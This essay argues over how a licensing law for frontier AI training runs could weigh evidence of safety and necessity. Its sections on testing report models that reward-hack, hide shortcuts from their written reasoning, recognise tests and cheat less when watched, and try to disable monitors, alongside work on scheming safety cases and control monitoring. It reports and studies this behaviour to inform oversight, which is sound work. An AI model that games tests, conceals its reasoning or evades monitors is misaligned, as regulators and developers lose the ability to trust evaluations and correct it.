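Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that Anthropic's draft would require the judge to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, but not how the public might suffer without one. A judge could hardly ignore that danger, since the government would have to prove a risk of mass casualties or huge damage to win. Even so, listing only the harms of blocking would give the developer's lawyers an extra argument after the government had proved its case.

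Critics also doubted that the department would have good evidence. Hashim reports that the draft does not require evaluators to be licensed and would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. The government would then have to prove its case with evidence gathered by someone the developer could pay.

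Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with workplace and chemical dangers. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used when it's needed." He said Anthropic had taken the harm thresholds from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

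Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with ordinary workplace dangers because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He also notes that the workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He thinks officials should be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court later. A short suspension followed by a prompt hearing would meet much of this objection and still limit abuse, if the government had to justify any extension.

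Anthropic's concern about abuse is understandable after the Commerce Department's letter of June 12. If the draft had been the government's only route, Commerce would have had to convince a judge that the weakness in Fable 5 created an imminent risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack, which would have been difficult given how sharply the two sides disagreed about the weakness. But Cimino also said that the draft would not replace export controls, which were the basis for the June letter. If he is right, Commerce could still have sent another such letter, even though the draft would have made a formal blocking order hard to get.

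Anthropic has promised to rewrite the parts of the draft that override state laws. In November, its chief executive set out principles for a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling them an early outline. They include a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, which would affect development as well as release. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). These principles are not statutory text, so they do not replace the October draft's test for blocking a model.

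### What could justify refusing a run

If the law copied the test in Anthropic's draft, the office could almost never refuse a license. The developer in the earlier example trained its last model with 10²⁶ FLOP and wants to use ten times as much for the next. Even with 75,000 H200 chips, the run would take more than a year, so any harm from releasing the model would be too distant to count as imminent. Officials could perhaps meet the test if they expected the model to escape control during training, but they would have to prove this about a model that did not yet exist.

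A test based on significant risk would give them more to work with. Some relevant facts are available before training starts:

- **Security.** The office could hire specialists to attack the data center. If they managed to copy the previous model's weights, a thief could probably copy the new model's weights too.
- **The previous model.** If it already gives serious help with biological weapons and its safeguards keep failing, a larger successor is likely to be at least as dangerous without better safeguards.
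- **The developer's record.** Officials might find that the company lied in an earlier application or ignored the conditions of a license.
- **The plan for the run.** The application might contain no tests during training, or no way to stop the run if a test went badly.

The developer could fix most of these problems and apply again. The hardest case is a competent company with good security, an honest record and a sensible plan, whose next model might still be dangerous. The office's reasons for worry would apply to every frontier run of that size. If those reasons were enough to refuse a license, the presumption of approval would have little effect, and if they were not, the office would have to approve the run.

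The drug rule's provision for holding applications that lack information could have a similar effect. Nobody can fully describe what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so an official could call every application inadequate. To prevent this, the law would have to list information that a developer can supply, such as test results for its previous model and a forecast of the new model's abilities, with the reasoning behind it. The office could then hold an application that lacked the forecast, but not one whose forecast was uncertain.

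Attaching conditions to an approval would help with the hard case. The office could approve the run but require a pause at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the way through, to test the partly trained model. The law would have to specify what happens if the tests are inconclusive. If the developer may continue unless officials object, the presumption of approval still applies. If the developer must wait for a second approval and prove that continuing is safe, the presumption becomes one of denial at the pause.

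## Evidence of safety before the model exists

When a developer applies for a training license, the model doesn't exist yet, so officials have only indirect evidence, such as tests of earlier models, forecasts of the new model's abilities and the precautions for the run. None of these alone is likely to overcome a presumption of denial, at least under a "clear and convincing" standard. A combination might, if the license permits little more than training.

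A training license that also covered release would require the developer to show that the finished model will be acceptably safe with millions of users. If release or wide internal use requires a second approval, the developer only has to rule out earlier harms, such as thieves copying the weights, the model escaping control during training or testing, or employees misusing it. That is easier to show because it concerns one company's buildings, computers and staff.

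### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim states what is safe, in what setting and to what degree. The evidence is facts such as test results and inspection reports. The argument connects the two by splitting the claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. For a training-only license, the main claim might be that the chance of a catastrophe before the next approval is below a stated limit. The argument would split this into claims about theft, escape and misuse by staff, and then split the claim about theft into claims about the building, the network and the employees with access.

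Belfield notes that nuclear plants need similar cases, and AI researchers adapted the method in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the model is trustworthy despite its abilities, or other trustworthy AI systems judge it safe. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute then helped write worked examples. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) drafted a template for arguing that a model is unable to carry out dangerous cyberattacks, and Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) sketched an argument based on outside controls.

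Google DeepMind applied the method to a real model in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*. It claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer does not share. It argued that harmful scheming requires both stealth, the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about the model's own deployment. As evidence, it cited the model's poor results on tests of these abilities.

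Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on this safety case for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise its clarity but dispute its claim that a model would need stealth to cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a mistaken software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents happened through privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls, without any stealth. The reviewers also found no definition of "severe harm" and no account of who would use the model inside a company with about 185,000 employees.

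Another of the reviewers' objections matters even more for a training license. The safety case relies on the model lacking situational awareness, but the developer is working to increase situational awareness because it makes a model more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to state which observations would invalidate it. An argument from inability is weak support for a frontier run, since the run is meant to produce a more able model. Applicants would probably have to rely on controls instead.

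The review took about four person-months, even though it covered only one argument about one kind of risk and the reviewers had little contact with the developer. A licensing office that gave five specialists 30 days to review a whole application would have about five person-months, only slightly more.

Developers' safety reports now cover much of what a full safety case would need. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, with threat models and capability assessments. It also covers outside testing and the key assumptions behind its loss-of-control assessment. An applicant could file such a report on its previous model, but would have to add a case for the new run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI safety cases for focusing on deployment and argues that they should cover a system's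 whole life.

Developers now mostly judge this evidence themselves. Under a version of Anthropic's policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was safely below a capability threshold, and had to inform the board and the company's trust before going ahead. Under licensing, an official would make that decision and would need a published test.

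The law could state the test as a broad principle or as detailed rules. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and close oversight, because detailed rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They assume that developers can cope with the uncertainty, which is more doubtful under a presumption of denial, because an applicant who misjudges a vague principle is refused a license. A published sample application would reduce this risk, as long as developers could still make a different argument.

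### Tests of the preceding model

The developer's previous model is the closest thing to the new one that anyone can test. Good results are evidence that the developer's training methods and safeguards work, and that a somewhat larger model trained the same way will behave similarly. But if the failures that matter are rare, it takes a lot of testing to show even that the methods and safeguards worked on the previous model.

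Suppose the developer wants to show that its previous model tries to disable its monitors in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no attempts in *n* independent, representative trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To get the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials with no attempts. If the model makes an attempt in one trial, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total.

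A lower standard of proof requires fewer trials. The table shows how many are needed if the reviewer initially considers every failure rate equally likely.

| Confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 50% ("more likely than not") | About 6,900 |
| 75% ("clear and convincing") | About 13,900 |
| 95% | About 30,000 |

Even this limit may be too loose. If employees gave the model a million tasks while the license was in force, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 100 attempts to disable the monitors.

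Public tests are far smaller. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December 2026 comparison by the safety company Gray Swan that used 25 scenarios, with each variant repeated five times. It measured reward hacking, in which a model fools the scoring system instead of doing the task properly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

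With one variant per scenario, running each of the 25 scenarios five times makes 125 runs. A model with a perfect score could still cheat in up to 2.4% of such tasks, which is 240 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. If the five repeats of a scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 25 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 11%. A test of this size can't show that failures are rare, though it can easily separate the best models from the worst.

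The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the argument for counting such results at all. Good behavior on low-stakes tasks is much weaker evidence of safety than cheating is of larger problems, because the model may never have met a situation in which misbehaving would gain it much.

Results from the old model apply only partly to the new one. The old model may have failed to defeat its monitors because it lacked the skill, and employees will probably give a more capable successor harder tasks and wider access. More trials on the old model don't reduce this uncertainty. If a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that the new model will differ enough to make the old results irrelevant, even a million clean trials can support no more than 70% confidence, unless other evidence covers that 30%. This would satisfy a "more likely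 than not" standard but not a "clear and convincing" standard of 75%. Tests of the old model could therefore rebut a weak presumption of denial for a small increase in computation, but probably not a strict one for a run ten times as large.

Testers can also miss an ability because nobody has designed a test for it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

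### When models hide shortcuts or recognize tests

Developers often check a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer, for signs of cheating. In October 2026, Google reported on a small training run in which a penalty for cheating had also affected this reasoning. In the passage that Cheng quotes, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

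In a comparable run without visibility of the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The penalized run was not part of any production model, so it doesn't show how often Google's released models hide shortcuts. But it shows how a developer could honestly report a steep fall in suspicious reasoning while its model was cheating more. A licensing office would need to know whether training had put pressure on the reasoning before giving any weight to a lack of suspicious reasoning.

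Models can also recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. They scored each model by how reliably it rated test transcripts as more test-like than real ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

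The benchmark measures whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they act on it. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same when they state that they are in a test. More recent results are less comforting. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line identifying it as part of a benchmark on agent behavior. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

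peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses one environment and an unusually blunt announcement. Still, if a developer tested Fable 5.2 only in settings that were obviously tests, it could understate the cheating rate about fivefold. Thirty thousand trials of that kind would give a precise estimate of the wrong number, because a larger sample reduces random error but leaves this bias in place.

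*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs referred to being in a test so often that the results were unreliable.

Researchers have a partial remedy for models that behave differently when tested. Hua and colleagues trained a model to change its behavior when it detected a test, then adjusted its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. A licensing law would have to require access to the model's internals for regulators to rely on this method. The result also comes from a model the researchers had built to have the problem, and they knew what correct behavior looked like.

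### Forecasts from computation

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to earlier training runs, that use the amount of computation and data to predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text. A developer can make this forecast before training the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, would require applicants to forecast performance at several points during the run and give a tolerance range for each forecast.

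It is hard to predict a particular dangerous ability from improvements in text prediction. A model's average error may fall smoothly while its skill at breaking into computers rises suddenly. Researchers have therefore tried to forecast specific behaviors. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work that uses smaller models and partly trained versions of a model to forecast whether the full model will memorize a given passage. A missed warning in that setting is worse than a false alarm, because it means training a full model that leaks the passage rather than wasting a cheap trial run. A licensing office faces a similar imbalance whenever a wrongful approval would do more harm than a wrongful denial.

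The survey also describes how researchers can see some abilities earlier by giving a smaller model extra training on a target task, which may bring out an ability that would otherwise emerge only in a more capable model. Another method uses measurements taken during training to predict later reward hacking. It scores 0.82 on the same scale as the test-recognition results, which means it would rank a random case that later shows reward hacking above a random case that doesn't about 82% of the time. That is good enough to decide where to look more closely, but it leaves a lot of room for error in deciding whether a run is safe.

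Forecasts could support the claim that a model trained with modestly more computation will stay below some danger threshold. They are less reliable if the developer has also changed its methods. Officials could check how accurate the developer's earlier forecasts were, which would be better evidence than the elegance of the formula. But even an accurate forecast doesn't make a run safe, since a developer might correctly predict that its next model will be able to design a dangerous virus. A forecast can therefore rebut a presumption of denial only together with precautions adequate for the predicted abilities.

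*Certified Safe* deals with some of the uncertainty through a safety buffer, which requires precautions strong enough for somewhat more advanced abilities than the developer expects. Developers also have a reason to forecast accurately, because overestimating the model's abilities means paying for unnecessary security, while underestimating them risks a pause in training.

### Security, internal use and monitoring

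Officials can inspect security before training starts. The research organization RAND has defined five levels of protection for model weights, from SL1 to SL5. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached SL3, the level likely to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, or the higher levels needed to protect against states. *Certified Safe* suggests certifying data centers in advance for models up to a given level of capability, so that officials would not have to inspect the same building for every application.

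Good security is evidence only that the model won't be stolen. A company with perfect security could still lose control of its model or misuse it. An inspection can also miss a weakness, and the defenses that protected the last model may not be enough for a more valuable one. Security alone could not overcome a presumption of denial, but without it no other evidence would be enough, since a thief could remove every other safeguard.

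Limits on internal use can remove much of the remaining risk, because a model with few users and no connection to outside systems has fewer ways to do harm. A developer might propose to let 50 named employees test the new model on isolated computers, but not use it to write company software until the next approval. However, developers have strong reasons to use their best models, and Google's report found that AI was already automating some parts of the company's AI research. A promise of limited use is therefore weak evidence unless officials can enforce it by checking access records and revoking the license.

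Monitoring can catch what these limits don't prevent. In the sketch by Korbak and colleagues, a "red team" sets up a model to try to steal data from its own developer, and the developer measures how often its safeguards stop the attempt. The developer doesn't have to prove that the model would behave well on its own, because the test assumes it wouldn't. This avoids part of the problem with models that recognize tests. But the red team has to work with an existing model, and the new one may be better at getting past the monitors. Google's finding on hidden shortcuts is also a reason for caution about monitors that mainly read written reasoning.

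Officials also need to monitor the computation to check that the developer is training only the licensed model. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data center. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

Strong security, isolated testing and independently tested monitoring could together make a convincing case that a training-only license is safe. They provide less evidence that it is safe to license use by thousands of employees, and very little that public release is safe.

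### When the regulator has to prove danger

Under a presumption of approval, the same gaps in the evidence weaken the regulator's case. If an evaluator refuses to assess the previous model because that model can detect tests, a developer who must prove safety loses that part of its case. A regulator who must prove danger gains little from the refusal, because an unreliable test doesn't show that the model is unsafe. The side with the burden of persuasion therefore has more reason to pay for better tests.

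The regulator has one statistical advantage, which is that refuting a claim of a low failure rate takes far fewer trials than supporting it. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. But if the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of any failure in 500 representative trials would be just under 5%, so a single failure would be strong evidence against the developer's claim.

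Trials can show how often failures happen only if they resemble ordinary use. A specialist who finds one successful attack after months of trying has shown that the failure is possible, but not how common it is. That may be enough for theft or deliberate misuse, because a determined attacker will also search for a method that works. For accidents in routine work, the regulator would need a random sample of tasks.

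Paired tests like peralice's would also be useful. The regulator could give the previous model the same tasks with and without signs of a test. A large gap in behavior would undermine the developer's clean results and, if the model behaved badly when it saw no signs of a test, would also be evidence of danger. To run such tests, officials would need a legal right to use the model and examine its training records before they decide.

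The developer's own forecast may be the best evidence. If the company expects the new model to give serious help with biological weapons, and its safeguards against such misuse regularly fail on the current model, the regulator can judge the risk without making its own forecast. A developer might respond by understating the ability it expects. Officials could compare the forecast with what the company has told investors and make a dishonest forecast grounds for revoking the license.

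Finding a flaw in the developer's safety case is a weaker rebuttal than showing that the model is dangerous. The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital examples undermine the argument that severe harm requires stealth, but they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Such a flaw might be enough to refuse a license under a presumption of denial. Under a presumption of approval, the regulator would also have to show that the harm the safety case failed to rule out was plausible, unless the law let it refuse applications with inadequate information.

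### Licenses granted in stages

Nuclear regulators have faced a milder version of the same problem, because a company has to start building a reactor before anyone can test the finished plant. Section 2.325 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules has long put the burden of proof on the applicant unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. The applicant has to show reasonable assurance that the plant will adequately protect the public. Reasonable assurance is less than certainty, and in a 2009 case on the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, the Commission refused to equate it with 95% confidence or any other percentage.

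"Reasonable assurance" would be a vaguer standard in a law on training runs than in reactor licensing. Engineers can test a reactor's pumps and valves separately, then use decades of failure records and well-understood physics to help calculate how the parts will behave together. Developers have no comparable way to calculate a model's behavior from its parts. Without one, two officials could read the phrase very differently, so the law would need a clearer test.

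The traditional two-step procedure for reactors is a more useful precedent. The Commission can issue a construction permit while some safety questions are still open, if it has reasonable assurance that the applicant will resolve them before construction ends. The applicant then needs a separate license to operate the reactor. The US Supreme Court upheld this approach in 1961, in a case about the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. The government's expert advisers had doubted that they had enough information to show the reactor would be safe at that site. The majority accepted the construction permit because the regulator would have to make a full safety finding before the reactor could operate.

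Justice Douglas objected in dissent that once a company had spent millions on a plant, the momentum would favor the applicant over the public. Fermi 1 received its operating license, and part of its fuel melted in October 1966, though nobody was injured. One accident doesn't prove that the regulator would have decided differently without the sunk cost, but Douglas's worry applies to any license granted in stages.

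Unlike a half-built reactor, which contains no fuel and can't melt down, a half-trained model already works. Employees can run it and thieves can copy it, so a training license would have to require full security from the first day.

*Certified Safe* applies the idea to AI with a series of gates. Before training, the developer would file the model's design and data, a timeline, the forecasts, its safety measures and evidence of site security. During training, it would save and test intermediate versions of the model. If a result fell outside the forecast's tolerance range, the developer would have to revise its later forecasts and perhaps strengthen security. A board could stop a run in extreme cases, for example if the model matched the best existing ones a third of the way through and seemed likely to improve much further. Deployment would need another approval.

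A promise to test checkpoints isn't evidence that a run is safe, so it could not rebut a presumption of denial alone. What it does is reduce how much the first application has to prove. In the earlier example of a run ten times as large as the developer's last one, the office could divide the 10²⁷ FLOP like this:

| Approval | Computation allowed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First | Up to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Tests of the previous model, forecasts, security inspection, monitoring tests |
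| Second | Up to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Tests of the model at 2 × 10²⁶, compared with the forecasts |
| Third | Up to 10²⁷ FLOP | Tests of the model at 5 × 10²⁶, and updated security |
| Fourth | Wide internal use or release | A full safety case for the finished model |

With stages, officials judge a model that uses at most two and a half times the computation of the last one tested, rather than ten times. They still have to rely on forecasts, but the forecasts cover a much smaller increase.

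The cost of pausing would be noticeable but not prohibitive. With 75,000 H200 chips at $2 an hour each, the computation costs $3.6 million a day and takes about 400 days. Two pauses of two weeks each would add about $100 million, or 7%, if the chips sat idle.

Checkpoint tests also have weaknesses. A partly trained model may have abilities that appear only after further training on particular tasks, so testers would have to do some of that training themselves. Models can also recognize tests more often as a run progresses. Li and colleagues report that the share of cases in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. Good behavior in later checkpoints may therefore be the hardest to trust, even though those checkpoints most resemble the final model.

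The first stage would cost about $290 million, so Douglas's worry about momentum would already apply at the first pause. Officials could reduce that momentum by specifying in the license, before the developer spends the money, which test results will stop the run. Under a presumption of denial at every pause, a developer with inconclusive results would have to stop, but it would keep the checkpoint and could apply again when it had better evidence.

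## Evidence of necessity

A developer that can't prove its training run is safe may argue that the public needs the run anyway. Export officials weigh a simple form of this argument when they make exceptions for humanitarian needs, and exporters of H200 chips must make a related prediction about American chip supply. Regulators of ozone-depleting chemicals, toxic pigments and virus experiments have judged fuller versions of the argument.

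Necessity evidence has to support four claims:

- The aim is important enough to justify some risk. Preventing a pandemic would qualify under almost any law, and a better shopping assistant under almost none.
- The run would advance the aim. The developer has to explain who would use the model, how, and what would change as a result.
- No permitted alternative would serve. Alternatives include existing models, a run below the licensing threshold, and methods that don't use AI.
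- The run is no larger than the aim requires, in computation or in capability.

The law should state whether the standard of proof applies to each claim or to all four together. Suppose a reviewer thinks each claim is 80% likely to be true, and the claims are independent. The chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The developer would meet a "clear and convincing" standard of 75% on every claim, even though at least one claim is probably false. To reach 75% overall, it would need about 93% on each. The gap is smaller if the claims tend to be true together, but the choice between the two standards could still change the outcome of many applications.

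### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets countries ask to keep producing or importing a banned chemical for particular uses. Under the treaty's *Decision IV/25*, a use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and if no feasible alternative is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, countries may produce the chemical only if they have taken all economically feasible steps to minimize its use and emissions, and if existing stocks can't meet the need.

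Governments nominate uses for exemption, an expert body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), reviews them, and the member countries decide together. Most exemptions for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) went to asthma inhalers. UNEP's *Essential-use exemptions approved by the Meetings of the Parties* shows the American allowance for CFCs falling from 4,263 tonnes for 1996 to 92 tonnes for 2010, as manufacturers switched to other propellants.

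The members wrote a looser test for methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill soil pests. A use counts as "critical" if losing the chemical would cause "significant market disruption" and the user has no feasible alternative. The rules on emissions and stocks are similar, but applicants must also show that they are trying to develop alternatives. UNEP's *Decision XXXV/15* repeats that developed countries need research programs for this purpose. A draft handbook UNEP circulated in 2005 makes the nominating country responsible for supplying enough information.

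Developed countries had to stop ordinary use of methyl bromide at the start of 2005. TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) records the critical-use exemptions they requested and received after that. The final approval, for 2025, is in UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8*.

| Year of use | Requested (tonnes) | Approved (tonnes) | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
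| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 86% |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 84% |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 80% |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 100% |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 100% |

Countries won approval for over 80% of the amounts they requested, but the exemptions didn't undo the ban, because requests fell by 97% between 2005 and 2014. TEAP warns that part of this fall may reflect the use of old stocks rather than new methods. Still, a test that most of the requested amounts passed was compatible with a near-complete phase-out, though the phase-out took twenty years.

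TEAP's specialists could also recommend that the members approve only part of a request. They had standard doses, such as 200 kilograms per hectare for certified plant nurseries, and recommended less than a country requested if it assumed a higher dose without a good reason. If a country did not show that part of its demand had no alternative, they could recommend a smaller amount or ask for more information. A licensing office could likewise approve a smaller training run than the developer wanted. But AI has no equivalent of a standard dose, so the office would need evidence of how much computation each aim requires.

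The condition about stocks was harder to enforce. American companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004, more than the 9,553 tonnes that the treaty's members approved for the United States for 2005. TEAP notes that private owners might not make their stocks available for critical uses, and that trade needs some reserves. Morrissey (2006) reports in *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that some member countries and environmental advocates resisted the American exemptions. Existing AI models are a similar stock. If a rival's model could already do the job, the office would have to find out whether the intended users could access it.

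The last request came from a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, Canada. The provincial government let the nursery use a mixture of methyl bromide and chloropicrin, another fumigant, but prohibited chloropicrin alone because it might contaminate groundwater. Tests since 2015 had detected neither chemical in the groundwater, and TEAP thought chloropicrin could replace the mixture if the province allowed it. The nursery therefore needed methyl bromide partly because of another regulator's rule. A developer might similarly claim that hospitals need its new model because privacy rules prevent them from using an existing one. Changing those rules could be much safer than licensing the run.

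The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Critical Use Exemption Information* says each round of these reviews took up to three years, so growers had to predict which alternatives would be available by then. A three-year forecast of which AI models will be available would be of very little use.

### Hazardous chemicals in Europe

The European Union's REACH regulation requires companies to get authorization for certain hazardous chemicals, including some that cause cancer. Under Article 60, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021), the European Commission must grant authorization if the risk is adequately controlled. If the applicant can't show this, the Commission may grant authorization only if the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

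The case concerned two lead chromate pigments, one yellow and one red, used in products such as road markings, warning signs and paint for steel bridges. The pigments can cause cancer and harm reproduction. The supplier DCC Maastricht applied in 2013 to sell them for six uses. The Commission found that the risk wasn't adequately controlled but authorized the uses in 2016 by the second route. It did so even though two EU countries and Norway had said nobody there used the pigments in yellow road paint. One of those EU countries had banned that use 20 years earlier.

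The authorization covered only products that could not perform as needed without the pigments. It also required the supplier's customers to report on possible alternatives by the following June. Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the authorization in 2019.

The Court of Justice upheld the annulment. It confirmed that the applicant must show that no suitable alternative is available, and accepted that the Commission may approve an application if only "negligible" uncertainty remains. But the Commission couldn't authorize a use first and check for alternatives afterward. Limiting the authorization to necessary uses didn't make it valid, because that condition merely repeated the legal test.

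The Commission had also argued that it could reject any alternative that performed worse than the pigments. The Court replied that such a rule would defeat the law's purpose of replacing dangerous chemicals. This reasoning is especially relevant to AI because a larger model will usually be better at something than its predecessor. A developer allowed to reject every slightly weaker alternative could therefore nearly always show necessity.

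The European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020) defines a suitable alternative, following the 2019 judgment, as one that is safer, feasible and available in the EU, and that works outside the laboratory. The Commission may still authorize an applicant that can't feasibly use a suitable alternative yet, provided the applicant submits a plan and timetable for switching. This compromise fits training runs poorly because a developer that has paid for a powerful model has little reason to delete it when an alternative becomes practical, whereas a paint maker can stop buying a pigment.

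Under REACH, delay can also undermine the burden of proof. A company that applies by the deadline may keep using the chemical until the Commission decides. Annulling the lead chromate authorization alone would therefore have let DCC Maastricht continue selling without the authorization's limits, including annual caps of 2,100 tonnes for the yellow pigment and 900 for the red. The Court had to keep the annulled decision in effect until the Commission made a new one.

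The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* found that the Commission took 14.5 months on average to prepare a draft decision, against a legal limit of three. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, argued that officials should refuse applications with serious gaps instead of spending months trying to fill them. The Commission blamed complex cases, incomplete applications and a rising workload. It denied being lenient toward applicants, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will be more transparent in its decisions*. If AI developers could train while their applications were pending, they would gain even more from delay, because the run might finish before the decision.

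REACH's strictness is hard to judge from its approval rate. The European Chemicals Agency's *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021) counts 288 Commission decisions by December 2020 but doesn't separate approvals from refusals in that total. Some applications do fail. CDX, a trade source, reports that a 2026 Commission list includes applications for lead chromate compounds among those withdrawn or refused.

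Changes in use are more informative. When 24 early authorizations came up for review, the annual volume that companies applied for had fallen by 97%, from 19,000 tonnes. ECHA regards this as strong evidence of substitution. It also estimates that the benefits of continued use were about 20 times the remaining health risks, but applicants supply much of the evidence on benefits.

The agency has one useful check on that evidence, which is to publish information about each proposed use and invite outsiders to suggest alternatives. In the lead chromate case, one respondent said that substitutes were available, under certain conditions, for every use in the application. An AI licensing office could publish a developer's stated aim without revealing the training plan, and ask whether anyone could achieve it with an existing model.

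### The 2014 pause on virus experiments

In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more able to spread among them through the air. It also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project by finding that it was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security.

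The pause initially affected 21 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health, and the agency exempted 10 of them over the next three years. Some of the exempted work aimed to adapt the MERS virus to mice. Ordinary mice don't readily catch MERS, so researchers needed an animal model in which to test vaccines and treatments. Other scientists can check this specific link between an experiment and an important aim.

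The exemption was worded much more loosely than the ozone or REACH tests. It didn't define "urgently" or require a separate finding that no safer experiment would answer the question. The official who decided on exemptions also led the agency funding the research. Nearly half the projects were exempted, but that count doesn't show whether many were urgent or the test was easy to pass.

The government ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review framework for funding research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. Urgency alone no longer justified funding, and reviewers had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method would work equally well, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely.

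### Instead of safety, or in addition to it

Lawmakers could let proof of necessity replace proof of safety, as the 2014 exemption did, or require both. The choice could decide the earlier application for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as large as the developer's last one. Suppose the law presumes denial and requires the reviewer to be 75% convinced that the run is acceptably safe, but the reviewer is only 60% convinced. If the developer also convinces the reviewer, to the required standard, that hospitals need the model to defend their networks, the run would be approved under the first rule and denied under the second.

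| What the developer proves | Necessity can replace safety | The law requires both |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and necessity | Approve | Approve |
| Safety only | Approve | Deny |
| Necessity only (this application) | Approve | Deny |
| Neither | Deny | Deny |

Letting necessity replace safety as the test for a license is a problem because useful capabilities are often dangerous. A model that can find obscure flaws in hospital software can help attackers as well as defenders. The developers with the best evidence of necessity may therefore be planning some of the riskiest runs.

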